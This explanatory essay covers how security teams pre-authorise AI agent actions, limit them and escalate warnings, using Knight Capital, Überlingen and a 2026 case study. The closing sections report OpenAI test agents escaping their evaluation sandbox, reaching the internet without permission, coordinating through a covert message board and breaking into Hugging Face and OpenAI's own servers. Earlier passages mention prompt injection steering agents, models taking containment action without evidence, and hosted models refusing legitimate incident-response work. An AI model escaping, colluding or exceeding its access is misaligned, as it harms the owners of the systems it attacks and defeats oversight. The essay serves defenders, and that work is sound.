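When serious harm can happen before a person has time to decide how to respond, someone has to make the decision before the incident starts. If an intruder acts faster than the operator, people can affect the outcome only through a rule they wrote earlier.

Such a rule must specify which action the system may take, on what evidence, on how many machines and for how long. One for the night shift might read: "Agents may isolate a laptop if both the identity log and the endpoint log show the stolen account on it. All agents together may isolate no more than three laptops in ten minutes. An operator must review each isolation within an hour." The finance and security teams can debate the wording in a meeting beforehand, because a 27-second breakout leaves no time to do so.

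### A threshold for acting at once

Suppose an agent could contain a machine immediately or ask the operator first. Let $p$ be the chance that the alert is real, $L$ the extra loss if it is real and containment waits for a person, and $C$ the cost of containing a machine that nobody has attacked. Acting at once does harm only when the alert is false, so it costs $(1-p)C$ on average. Waiting does harm only when the alert is real, so it costs $pL$. The system should act at once if $pL$ is larger than $(1-p)C$, which means

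$$p > \frac{C}{C + L}$$

In the earlier comparison of approval and veto, $p$ was the chance that the proposed action was wrong. That comparison covered requests nobody answers, whereas here a person answers late. The disruption from containing a real attack can be left out here, because the person would have ordered the same containment anyway.

Suppose that wrongly isolating one laptop does one unit of harm, so $C = 1$, and that waiting would do 20 units, so $L = 20$. The threshold is then 1/21, or about 5%. If $C = 500$ and $L = 200$ for cutting off the payment system, the threshold is 500/700, or about 71%. These values are invented, but the threshold depends only on the ratio of $C$ to $L$.

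A 5% threshold allows an agent to isolate laptops even if 19 out of 20 isolations are mistakes. About 9% of the 110 daily alerts in the earlier detector example were real, so the rule would let an agent act on all of them. If every alert concerned a different laptop, this would cause about 100 units of harm a day and prevent almost 200. But 100 employees losing their laptops on the same morning will overwhelm the help desk, so the total harm is probably more than 100 times that of a single mistaken isolation. Because the formula treats each action separately, it can't replace a limit on the number of actions.

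A team also has to estimate $p$, and the best basis is the share of similar past alerts that turned out to be real. An agent's own "95% likely malicious" is no substitute unless someone has checked how often such claims were right. If 14 of a team's 20 past alerts of one kind were real, the observed share is 70%, but with so few cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. The team can be confident that the true share is above the laptop's threshold but cannot tell whether it is above the payment system's. The formula is therefore most dependable for actions that do little harm if mistaken, where a rough estimate of $p$ is enough.

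$L$ depends on how long the operator takes to answer. If an idle operator could answer within seconds, $L$ for the payment system might be 10 instead of 200, which would raise the threshold to 98%. A rule based on response times from quiet nights will make the system wait too long in an incident.

### If the person may be wrong too

The formula assumes that the person decides correctly after the wait. Suppose instead that the operator approves containment for a share $a$ of false alerts and rejects it for a share $m$ of real ones, and that an attack nobody contains costs $M$. The threshold becomes

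$$\frac{(1-a)C}{(1-a)C + (1-m)L + mM}$$

If the operator approves 30% of false alerts and rejects 20% of real ones, and an uncontained attack on the payment system causes a loss of 1,000, the threshold falls from 71% to 49%, because both kinds of mistake make waiting for the operator less worthwhile.

If an operator approves everything, the threshold falls to zero, because asking them adds delay but no judgement. The system should instead compare acting with leaving the server connected. Acting is better if $p$ exceeds $C/(C+M)$, which is 33%. At 20%, the system should leave the server connected despite the zero threshold, and it should not rely on this operator's approval.

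A team should measure $a$ on the false alerts that the agent treated as real, since the operator would see only those. These alerts are likely to be persuasive, like the unsafe requests that people often approved in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues.

### Pre-authorised actions that people can reverse

The usual advice is to let the system act alone where a mistake would be small and easy to undo. Sasha Slankamenac of the consultancy Dariel told IT-Online that an agent can gather evidence or isolate one machine with little or no approval. An agent should have less authority over actions that are harder to reverse, affect more systems or change who has access to what.

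*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes software that compares each proposed action first with a list of forbidden actions, then with a list of permitted ones, and sends any action on neither list to a person. Checking the forbidden list first keeps a broad permission from overriding a ban. The software blocks safe actions if the categories are too coarse, and the lists become a burden to maintain if the categories are too fine.

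A system can often take a smaller action before anyone knows whether the attack is real. Aaron Bugal of the security vendor Sophos told PCQuest that a system can stop a user from opening further sessions while analysts investigate, though this disrupts some legitimate work. For the payments server, suppose that blocking only the finance account causes a loss of 10 if it is a mistake and prevents 60% of the loss from waiting, or 120. The threshold for blocking the account is then 10/(10 + 120), or about 8%, compared with 71% for cutting off the whole system.

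Slankamenac suggests that leaders might accept that one or two percent of an agent's actions will be mistakes that someone has to reverse by hand. The figure is offhand, and for laptops it looks far too strict. If the team allowed at most a 2% chance of error on any single isolation, the agent would need to be 98% sure, which makes sense only if a wrongful isolation does 49 times as much harm as a late one. In the example it does a twentieth as much. An average of 2% is easier to defend, because most isolations could rest on clear evidence while a few rested on weak evidence. A manager who sets such a target should say whether it is a limit on each isolation or an average.

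Reversing an action doesn't always reverse its effects. An operator can reconnect a laptop in minutes, but that doesn't help if its owner has already missed a 03:00 deadline to submit the payroll from it. A machine listed as a laptop may also have since taken over the warehouse's label printing. The rule should therefore treat any machine as important if its current use is unknown.

### Containment that lapses

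A timer can reduce the harm from a mistake. If the 500 units are the harm from a four-hour outage and build up evenly, a mistaken cut-off that ends after 30 minutes unless a person confirms it does 62.5 units of harm. As long as the operator decides within the half hour, the timed cut-off protects the server as well as a permanent one would.

| Action | Cost if wrong | Loss from waiting that it prevents | Threshold |
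|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate one laptop | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Block only the finance account on the payments server | 10 | 120 | 8% |
| Cut off the payment system for 30 minutes | 62.5 | 200 | 24% |
| Cut off the payment system until someone restores it | 500 | 200 | 71% |

A team that wants to protect payments faster may therefore gain more by redesigning the action than by improving the detector.

The containment could lapse during a real attack because the operator is busy. If the diagnosis takes 18 minutes, the request can wait in the queue for only 12 minutes before the 30-minute limit. Under the queue model used earlier, an operator at 90% utilisation would leave 18% of requests waiting longer than that. An intruder who recognises that the containment expires can also wait 30 minutes and then continue.

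When the timer runs out, the next step should depend on which machine was isolated. A laptop can stay isolated until somebody looks at it. The payments server could get back its link to the bank but not its link to the office network. The agent should not be able to renew its own timer, because a temporary measure would then become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

Timers can limit an agent's authority as well as its actions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, recommends explicit expiry times for any authority that an agent passes on.

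### Safe default states

A default state is what the system falls back to when it is uncertain, loses contact with the operator or breaks down. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. They also recommend graceful degradation, where the system keeps some functions when others fail.

Few fallback states are safe for everyone. During the San Francisco blackout, a stationary Waymo robotaxi blocked a fire truck, even though stopping seems the obvious choice for a robotaxi in doubt. Agents that stop and ask whenever they are uncertain similarly obstruct the operator, because all eight will be uncertain at once, early in an unfamiliar attack.

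The default therefore has to differ from machine to machine. The people who write the rule can ask, for each one, what should happen if the operator never answers. Isolating a laptop that shows signs of an intruder is reasonable. A payments server might keep processing payments but refuse new administrator logins. A machine that displays patients' heart rhythms should almost certainly stay connected.

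### Limits on rate and scope

Capping how many machines the agents can affect, and how quickly, limits the damage if the rule itself is wrong. Huang and Zhou recommend nested limits, from the files a program can touch, through its network access and request rate, to its total spending. An agent that escapes an inner limit still faces the outer ones. Tighter limits also reduce what the agent can do, and Huang and Zhou call finding the tightest workable set the central challenge.

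The limit has to apply to all agents together. If each of the eight agents may isolate three laptops in ten minutes, a shared mistake can disconnect 24. The system's permissions should also enforce the limit. Slankamenac points out that an agent will probably obey an instruction not to disable privileged accounts without approval, but if it really matters, the agent should not have permission to do so until someone approves.

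Limits work badly against a real attack that spreads fast. If ransomware reaches 40 laptops in ten minutes, a limit of three leaves 37 to the operator. An intruder can also use up the allowance by triggering alerts on machines of no value. One remedy is to reserve part of the allowance for important machines. The system can also wake a second person when it reaches the limit and offer the operator a single command that raises it for the next ten minutes, so that the operator doesn't have to decide about each remaining laptop separately.

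### Automatic pauses

Stock exchanges pause trading to give people time to think. American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, without anyone first having to judge whether the fall is justified. They do so again at 13%, and end trading for the day at 20%. The exchanges introduced these circuit breakers after the 1987 crash, and falling prices triggered them four times in March 2020.

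A pause delays lasting harm without requiring the operator to work faster. On the night shift, the payments server could hold any unusually large transfer for ten minutes. A legitimate transfer would arrive ten minutes late, but if the intruder sent it, the operator would have enough time to choose between prepared options.

People who know about a pause may act to avoid it. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt when its main index fell 5% and an early close at 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended the system. Critics argued that investors had rushed to sell before the halt. Similarly, an intruder who knows that large transfers wait ten minutes can send many small ones, so the server should also track the total amount transferred.

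### Stop controls and Knight Capital

A stop control lets a person, or a simple automatic check, halt the system. The Australian government's standard for its own agencies, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, requires kill switches and a way to restore the last known safe state. Both proved important at Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm that lost more than 460 million dollars on 1 August 2012. The main account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

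Knight's router divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July, a technician copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A change in 2005 had disabled the part that counted completed trades, so the function would no longer stop once an order had been filled, and nobody had tested it since. The new code reused the signal that had switched Power Peg on.

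Between 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Over the next 45 minutes, the faulty server turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Senior staff noticed large positions building up in one account as soon as the market opened. But the monitoring tool raised no automatic alerts, fell behind when trading was heavy and didn't display the account's limit, so the person watching had to know it.

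That limit was two million dollars, and it was not connected to the router. Knight ended up with about 6.65 billion dollars in unwanted positions, an average of almost 2.5 million dollars a second over the 45 minutes. At that pace, Knight would have passed the limit in under a second, too fast for any operator to enforce it by hand. An automatic cut-off could have enforced it, and Knight already had one for some strategies of a single trading group.

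Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router. Its technology team searched for the cause while orders kept going out. In one attempted repair, the team went back to the previous version, a standard safe default, by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. But the previous version was the dangerous one, and the old function then started on those servers too.

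The team tried to diagnose the problem when it needed to stop the system, which required much less knowledge. Comparing the orders that entered the router with those that left it would have shown that something was badly wrong, whatever the cause. The SEC found that Knight had no such check and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. According to the NYU School of Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the firm paid $12 million to settle the case.

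Knight needed its own way to stop trading because exchange circuit breakers respond to price moves. Knight was buying some shares and selling others, which need not move a whole index. Breakers for individual shares also existed in 2012, but a faulty router can trade a great deal before any one price moves far enough to trigger them. A security team that relies on its cloud provider or bank to notice abnormal activity runs the same risk that the outside safeguard will act too late or not at all.

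Stopping a system does not undo what it has done. Knight still owned the shares after the orders stopped. On the night shift, a stop control would leave some laptops isolated and perhaps a firewall change half finished, so the operator needs a list of every action still in effect. Stopping all eight agents would also end the defence, which might help an intruder. It would help to have one control that stops a single agent and another that stops all containment but lets agents keep collecting evidence. Both have to run on equipment the agents can't change, and the operator needs authority to use them without asking a manager first.

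### When the person and the machine disagree

Prepared rules can also contradict each other. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* describes the sequence of events.

An air traffic controller was handling the area alone from two workstations about three metres apart. Maintenance had disabled the visual collision warning and the main telephone line, so controllers in Germany who saw the danger could not reach him. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, their aircraft's collision-avoidance equipment gave an instruction to climb, and the cargo plane's equipment gave one to descend.

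The Russian copilot pointed out that the equipment was instructing them to climb. The commander answered that the controller was "guiding us down". The controller, who did not know about the equipment's instructions, repeated the order to descend and said the other aircraft was ahead and to the right, although it was approaching from the left. The cargo crew reported by radio that they were descending, but by then the controller was busy at the other workstation. Eight seconds later the copilot repeated that the instruction was to climb, but both aircraft were still descending when they collided.

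Each crew did what its training required. The Russian aircraft's manual put the controller's instructions first and described the equipment as an additional aid, while the cargo airline's manual told pilots to follow the equipment. According to the FAA, the collision would not have happened if both crews had followed the equipment.

German investigators explained that the equipment has to come first because it gives an instruction only when other means of keeping aircraft apart have failed, and checking with the controller uses up the time that remains. They accepted that a crew might then have to depart from a controller's instructions, FlightGlobal reports. In March 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets aviation rules, adopted clearer procedures requiring pilots to follow the equipment and never manoeuvre against it. The procedures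 took effect that November.

The same kind of conflict had almost caused a collision in Japan in January 2001, when a crew obeyed a mistaken controller and descended against the equipment's advice. The pilots avoided it with a violent manoeuvre that seriously injured nine people. Japan's recommendations did not reach ICAO until a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

The priority given to collision-avoidance equipment does not justify letting an AI agent overrule the operator. That equipment has priority because it does one narrow job and coordinates its instructions between the two aircraft, which no person can do in the time available. An agent that judges whether a login is legitimate has neither advantage. As in aviation, though, everyone involved needs the same order of priority before the emergency. If the security team's agent isolates the payments server and the on-call engineer's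 agent detects an outage and reconnects it, each may be following its own team's rules correctly. The two teams therefore have to agree in advance whose instruction takes priority for that server.

The investigators also recommended showing controllers when the equipment had issued an instruction. An operator likewise needs to see an agent's action as soon as it begins, to avoid giving an order that contradicts it. A later version of the equipment can reverse its instructions in more situations, including some in which one crew does the opposite of what it was told.

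### Outages that the defence causes

Wrongful containment can do as much damage as an attack. In April 2010 an update to McAfee's antivirus software caused it to quarantine a Windows system file as malware, which left large numbers of computers restarting repeatedly. Each copy followed a pre-authorised rule on its own machine, and no shared limit stopped the error from spreading.

One reply is that automatic containment should be compared with what happens without it. Waiting also causes outages if the attack is real, and operators under pressure also isolate some machines wrongly. The threshold formula already includes the harm from mistakes, so it permits automatic containment only where the average result is better. But even then, one bad update could trigger the same mistake everywhere at once. Limiting rate and scope and trying new rules on a few machines first matter more than the threshold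 for managing that risk.

An attacker who wants to stop payments may also find it easiest to trigger a defence that stops them. A familiar example is typing wrong passwords until a system locks the real user out. AI agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, which Slankamenac warns can push an agent towards a particular action.

This weakens the threshold formula, because $p$ is the chance that the attack is real. If the attacker wants the server cut off, the attack is real, but containment completes it. For important systems, the team needs to estimate the chance that containment will reduce the harm, which may be much lower than $p$.

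How much an attacker gains by tricking an agent depends on the access they already have. An intruder with administrator rights on the payments server gains little, because they could switch it off directly, but someone who can only send emails gains a great deal. Text from outside the organisation should therefore never be enough on its own to trigger containment of an important system. The rule could require evidence that an outsider can't easily produce, such as a record from the login system together with one from the server.

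Limits also cap the harm an attacker can cause by triggering automatic actions. If the machine may isolate at most three laptops in ten minutes, an attacker could trigger 18 wrongful isolations in an hour. The resulting loss of 18 units is less than the loss from waiting during one real laptop attack. But if an attacker could trigger the payment system's 30-minute cut-off again each time it lapsed, four hours of this would cause the full loss of 500 units, and the timer would not have reduced it. The rule should therefore allow the machine to make the cut-off once a night and leave any repeat to a person.

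### Official guidance for critical infrastructure

Governments are more cautious about automatic action where computers control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and traffic signals. Nine agencies in seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), issued the main guidance on AI in such systems, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It holds people responsible for physical safety and advises caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice.

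Where AI does change how equipment runs, the agencies recommend building in points where a person can intervene, for example when a reading crosses a safety threshold or another sensor disagrees. Infrastructure owners should also decide in advance how poor the AI's performance must become before they return to a system without AI, and their incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. The agencies also tell owners to compare false alarms with the base rate of real events, as the calculation of $p$ requires, and warn that false alarms can lead to needless shutdowns.

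All of this is voluntary. Several companies that sell security or network products contributed to the document, though its warnings don't obviously benefit them.

The guidance on AI agents that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published in May 2026 is stricter. It covers agents in general, including those in critical infrastructure, and says that organisations should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Agents should not take high-impact actions without prior human approval, and system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when approval is needed. Several agents should agree before a moderate-stakes action is taken, and a person should also approve any high-stakes action. Agreement between agents offers less protection if they all run on the same model and read the same misleading log.

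After an incident with an AI agent, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated in August that a person should review, approve and monitor what agents do. The Digital Transformation Agency's standard allows more freedom, accepting either a human in the loop or a human on the loop as long as people can intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions.

None of these documents says what to do when the person can't answer in time. The agencies' examples of "prior human approval", such as checkpoints before a system reset or the deletion of critical records, suggest that they mean approval of each action, though the phrase might also include a rule that people approved last month. If each action needs approval, an agent isn't allowed to cut off the payments server by itself, even if the intruder needs only 20 seconds.

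A team that follows the strict reading can still let the agent take a smaller step, such as blocking the finance account, if the team has judged this to be low in impact. It can also give the urgent action to a fixed rule outside the agent, such as a server setting that refuses bulk copying of the password store. Like any playbook, such a rule will miss attacks that the team did not foresee, but the team can test it beforehand, and an attacker can't use misleading text to change what it does.

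## How a team shares the watch and escalates a warning

Rules agreed in advance cover only what their writers foresaw, so people have to handle the rest during the incident. Investigating, changing systems, answering managers and tracking what everyone has tried soon become too much for one operator. Colleagues can share the work, but they first need time to learn what has happened, and they may undo each other's repairs if nobody coordinates them.

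### One person directs

Software teams took their usual arrangement from the Incident Command System, which fire services in California developed in the 1970s after agencies fighting the same wildfires had struggled to work together. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) divides a response into four roles:

- **Command.** The incident commander keeps the overall picture, assigns tasks and makes decisions. The commander also holds every role that nobody else has taken.
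- **Operations.** This group works on the fault, and nobody outside it may change the systems.
- **Communications.** One person updates managers and customers, and often keeps the shared log.
- **Planning.** One person arranges relief for tired colleagues and lists the temporary changes that the team must reverse later.

A similar guide from PagerDuty, which sells software for on-call teams, tells the commander not to make repairs, even if the commander is the best engineer available. Anyone who reads a log closely is prone to attentional tunnelling, or focusing on one thing and missing others. If this happens to the commander, nobody is watching the incident as a whole.

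The best evidence on whether a team's leader should join in the hands-on work comes from medicine. In 1999 Simon Cooper and Alan Wakelam studied recordings of hospital teams trying to restart patients' hearts. Leaders who joined in the physical work organised their teams less well, and the teams performed worse. The study was small, and a leader may have joined in because the team was already struggling.

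A randomised trial by Sabina Hunziker and colleagues in 2010 avoids that problem. Medical students worked in threes on a simulated cardiac arrest. Some had received brief instruction in leadership, such as deciding what to do and telling the others, and the rest had received instruction in technique. Four months later, the teams with leadership instruction gave heart massage for 120 of the first 180 seconds, compared with 87 for the others. Clear direction therefore saved time even in a team of three, though the trial did not test whether the leader should stay out of the physical work.

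AI agents can take over much of the investigation and record-keeping, but they look less suited to command, which consists largely of deciding what not to do yet. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* describes OpenSec, a February 2026 test of four language models as incident responders. One model took containment action in every episode, before it had gathered evidence, and had a false-positive rate of 82.5%. The most restrained model's rate was 45%. All four identified the real threat when they acted, so their weakness was failing to hold back. Newer models may do better.

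### What the division saves and costs

If everyone in a group of $n$ people keeps everyone else informed, the group has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs to keep in agreement. With a commander at the centre, it has $n-1$ pairs. For six people, that is five pairs instead of 15.

A second person can shorten the wait for agents' requests, but how much depends on how the two divide the work. Suppose the night-shift operator spends 60% of the time on requests from the eight agents and 20% on calls and messages, and each item takes 45 seconds. The queue formula used earlier gives an average wait of three minutes for an agent's request. If a colleague takes command and handles all the calls and messages, the wait falls to 68 seconds. If the two instead share all the work, with whoever is free taking the next item, the standard formula for two servers gives a wait of nine seconds.

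Dividing the roles therefore makes the queue longer than sharing the work would. But the nine-second figure holds only if both people always know everything. If each has to ask what the other has done, and this adds about 32 seconds to every item, sharing the work is no faster than dividing the roles. Sharing also allows the two people to give the agents contradictory orders. A pair facing many simple, unrelated alerts should probably share them, but once the alerts belong to one intrusion, one person should take command.

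The commander also has to settle disagreements quickly. PagerDuty's guide suggests asking whether anyone strongly objects to a plan, rather than whether everyone agrees. Like a veto, this saves time but can mistake silence for agreement, since a colleague who says nothing may be reading a log and not listening. It would be safer to ask by name the person who knows the affected system best.

### Briefing and handover

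When an incident commander goes home, the team loses most of its overall picture of the incident. Google's handbook requires the outgoing commander to explicitly hand over command to the new one and stay on the call until the new one firmly accepts. Without that exchange, an incident can have two commanders or none.

Facts about an incident can be lost each time one person passes them to another. If each retelling has a 90% chance of preserving a given fact, the fact has a 73% chance of surviving three retellings. If the team needs five such facts to understand the incident, and each survives independently, the chance that all five arrive is only 21%. The last person can avoid the intermediate retellings by reading a written log.

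I-PASS, a hospital programme, teaches junior doctors to hand over patients in a fixed order: how ill the patient is, a summary, a list of actions, what might go wrong and what to do then, and a repetition by the receiving doctor. Amy Starmer and colleagues reported in 2014 that medical errors fell by 23% at nine children's hospitals after the programme began, while spoken handovers took about as long as before. They compared the same hospitals before and after, so other changes may have contributed.

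On the night shift, a handover in that order might read: "This is serious. Someone is using a stolen finance account on four machines. I have isolated the second laptop. You need to phone the account's owner. If the session on the payments server gets administrator rights, cut off the server." The colleague then repeats it back. This handover takes under a minute, while a colleague who starts by scrolling through eight agents' findings may need ten minutes.

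The log should also separate what people observed from what they concluded. "The account opened a session at 02:31" stays true whatever the team learns later, but "this is the finance team's late run" may be one person's guess. After two handovers, people tend to mistake such a guess for a checked fact.

### When to wake a colleague

A page is a message that needs an immediate answer, so it usually rings someone's phone until they respond. An escalation policy sets whom the software pages next if the first person does not answer. If each person has five minutes to answer and misses one page in ten, the software pages a second person after five minutes in 10% of cases, and a third after ten minutes in 1%.

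Those delays matter less than the decision to send the page. Suppose a colleague needs five minutes to answer, five to log in and five for a briefing. If the first alert comes ten minutes into an intrusion and the operator sends the page at once, the colleague can help from minute 25, shortly before the average breakout time of 29 minutes. If the operator finishes the 18-minute diagnosis first, help arrives at minute 43. An operator should therefore call for help as soon as they suspect an intrusion, even though it may be a false alarm.

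Google's handbook similarly advises teams to declare an incident early, for example when a problem remains unsolved after an hour of concentrated work. An hour is a reasonable limit when a service is slow, but far too long when there is an intruder.

### A weekend at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They escaped the test's closed environment, concluded that Hugging Face might have the answers, and went to get them. The SANS Institute published an account by Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem that calls this the first publicly documented attack with no person directing or supervising it.

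Hugging Face's timeline of 27 July covers about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July and 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, according to the summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The agents spent most of the first two days preparing elsewhere. Saturday was the busiest day, with 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds (noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*).

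Most of those actions failed. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying defenders had to connect "thousands of low-signal events across several systems", with the successful path hidden among the failures. Lee adds that each early probe fell below the threshold for escalation.

Hugging Face already used AI triage, and its *Security incident disclosure* (Thursday 16 July 2026) credits the software with linking the signals that revealed the intrusion. Tech Trenches says the software linked the signals but did not escalate the alert to the on-call team. According to noze, the software never raised the alerts' severity as it should have, and nobody connected the alerts while the attack was running.

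The accounts differ on whether the software made the connection in time, but both describe a warning that did not reach a person with enough urgency. The dates fit this. The agents first obtained data from a Hugging Face production machine early on Saturday, and the disclosure says the company detected and responded to the intrusion "earlier this week", which points to Monday. The agents' last recorded action came on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut off network access. (Tech Trenches dates containment to 16 July, which was the day of the disclosure.)

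Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This helps only if the software labels the signal as severe. If an alert never triggers a page, adding more people to the escalation list makes no difference. A team could add a second trigger that ignores the label and pages someone when, for example, three different systems raise weak alerts about the same account within an hour.

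Once people took over, they quickly closed the way in, replaced credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. Lee says they rebuilt about a third of the infrastructure from clean copies because they could not tell scattered test code from real hidden malware. He argues that rebuilding is better against this kind of intruder than trying to reconstruct its path, because the agents may have made up some of the evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which he co-wrote, lists replacing credentials on a large scale among the measures that worked.

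The team also recovered some of the attacking agents' logs from an outside server the agents had used as a base. Hugging Face used AI agents to put more than 17,000 recorded events in order, find the exposed credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this first reconstruction took hours instead of the usual days, but the detailed timeline came out two weeks after the attack ended.

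Thoroughness mattered as well as speed. According to noze, a simple scan of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets that the team later found by decoding the agents' traffic. Replacing only the credentials from the first scan would have left most of the exposed ones working.

### When hosted models refuse to help

Hugging Face began its analysis with leading models hosted by other companies. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safety measures blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. Noze and Tech Trenches identify the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

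The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model tested and ready before an incident. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

AI providers can't easily tell defenders from attackers, because both can make the same request and an attacker can claim to be a responder. One solution is to verify defenders in advance. Tech Trenches describes schemes at Anthropic and OpenAI that give approved security staff access to more sensitive work. An operator can't start an application during an incident, so a team that wants this access has to apply before one occurs.

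Running a model locally is also easier for Hugging Face than for most organisations. Tech Trenches points out that the company hosts models as its business and has the hardware and engineers. A smaller team could arrange access through the firm that covers its night shifts. Either way, the team should test its setup on real material from an old attack, because a drill with harmless sample text would not have revealed the refusals. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns against assuming that response tools will work on real attack material.

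### Seven weeks of warnings at OpenAI

Hugging Face had one weekend to notice the agents. OpenAI, whose August technical report gives its side, had signs of trouble much earlier.

Agents in training had begun leaving each other notes on an internal server that supplied software packages, and the notes grew into an improvised message board. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and also saw agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI does not say whom the team told.

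On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that its agents were using the package server to post messages to each other and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

The agents' activity overloaded the server, which failed late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders investigating the outage found that someone had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running in under five and a half hours. Responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it or understand its significance. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just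 after midnight UTC on 8 July.

By 19 July, the break-in at Hugging Face had ended and was public knowledge. At 12:03 UTC that day, a security tool flagged unusual account activity around the package server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets and took over one of the machines that the server ran on.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six workloads that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. They then blocked the evaluation from running.

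The decision of 27 June is understandable, though it looks worst in hindsight. The test asks agents to attack software, so a scan of the network could look like the test working as intended. An explanation like that makes an alert feel settled, but the responders had only learned where the activity came from, not whether it was safe.

Stopping that one run might not have prevented the break-in either. Other evaluations used the same server, and after the July rebuild, agents found a new way to leave messages. A pause would have helped mainly if OpenAI had stopped all such evaluations until someone understood what the agents were doing together.

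The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then OpenAI knew that the server had been a target and that its defences had failed. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes faculty member Jake Williams, who calls the failure to add enough monitoring "nothing short of negligence". OpenAI did remove the shared credential and restrict what agents could request from the server. These measures addressed the compromise that responders had found there, but OpenAI did not examine the agents' cooperation. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

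All three alerts came on a weekend, in UTC. The 19 July alert arrived shortly after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. OpenAI does not say that weekend staffing affected its response, and three dates are weak evidence. Still, these dates and Hugging Face's weekend are a good reason to hold some drills outside working hours.

### Two investigations of one attack

For several days the two companies investigated the same incident separately. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts this on 16 July, based on OpenAI's conference talk.)

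The connection came to light on 20 July. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files OpenAI's agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and that it had seen the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

If Hugging Face already had that server name on 17 July, exchanging a list of suspicious addresses and accounts that day might have revealed the connection before the agents attacked OpenAI's systems on 19 July. A victim has good reason not to give such a list to every worried customer, since one of them might be the attacker. Teams could agree beforehand on a contact at each major supplier to compare such details with in confidence.

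### Where the time went

The times in OpenAI's report allow a rough division of the 54 days between the first sighting and the first hours of 20 July.

| Period (UTC) | Length | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May to 27 June | 32 days | One team had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access |
| 27 June to 5 July, 19:50 | 8 days | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
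| 5 July, 19:50 to 6 July, 01:16 | 5 h 26 min | Responders shut down and rebuilt the server |
| 6 July to 19 July, 12:03 | 13 days | OpenAI resumed evaluations and did not realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| 19 July, 12:03 to 17:37 | 5 h 34 min | Responders investigated the new alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 to 20 July, 00:55 | 7 h 18 min | Responders stopped runs and began removing the agents' access |

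The three bursts of work add up to about 18 hours, less than 2% of the total. Faster shutdown tools could have saved part of those 18 hours. During the other seven weeks, people knew parts of the explanation, but nobody with the authority to stop the evaluations had put them together.

Containment also took longer than the table suggests. Stopping the immediate harm took hours, but finding everything that might cause it again took more than a week. OpenAI reported that by 23 July the workloads of the model family behind most of the attack had been shut down. It stopped all training and use of the model itself on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

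### What OpenAI plans to change

OpenAI is building a tool that would let responders find and halt evaluations across the company by type of work, agent or task. It might have shortened the last stage considerably on 19 July. It would have made no difference on 27 June, when the staff chose not to stop anything.

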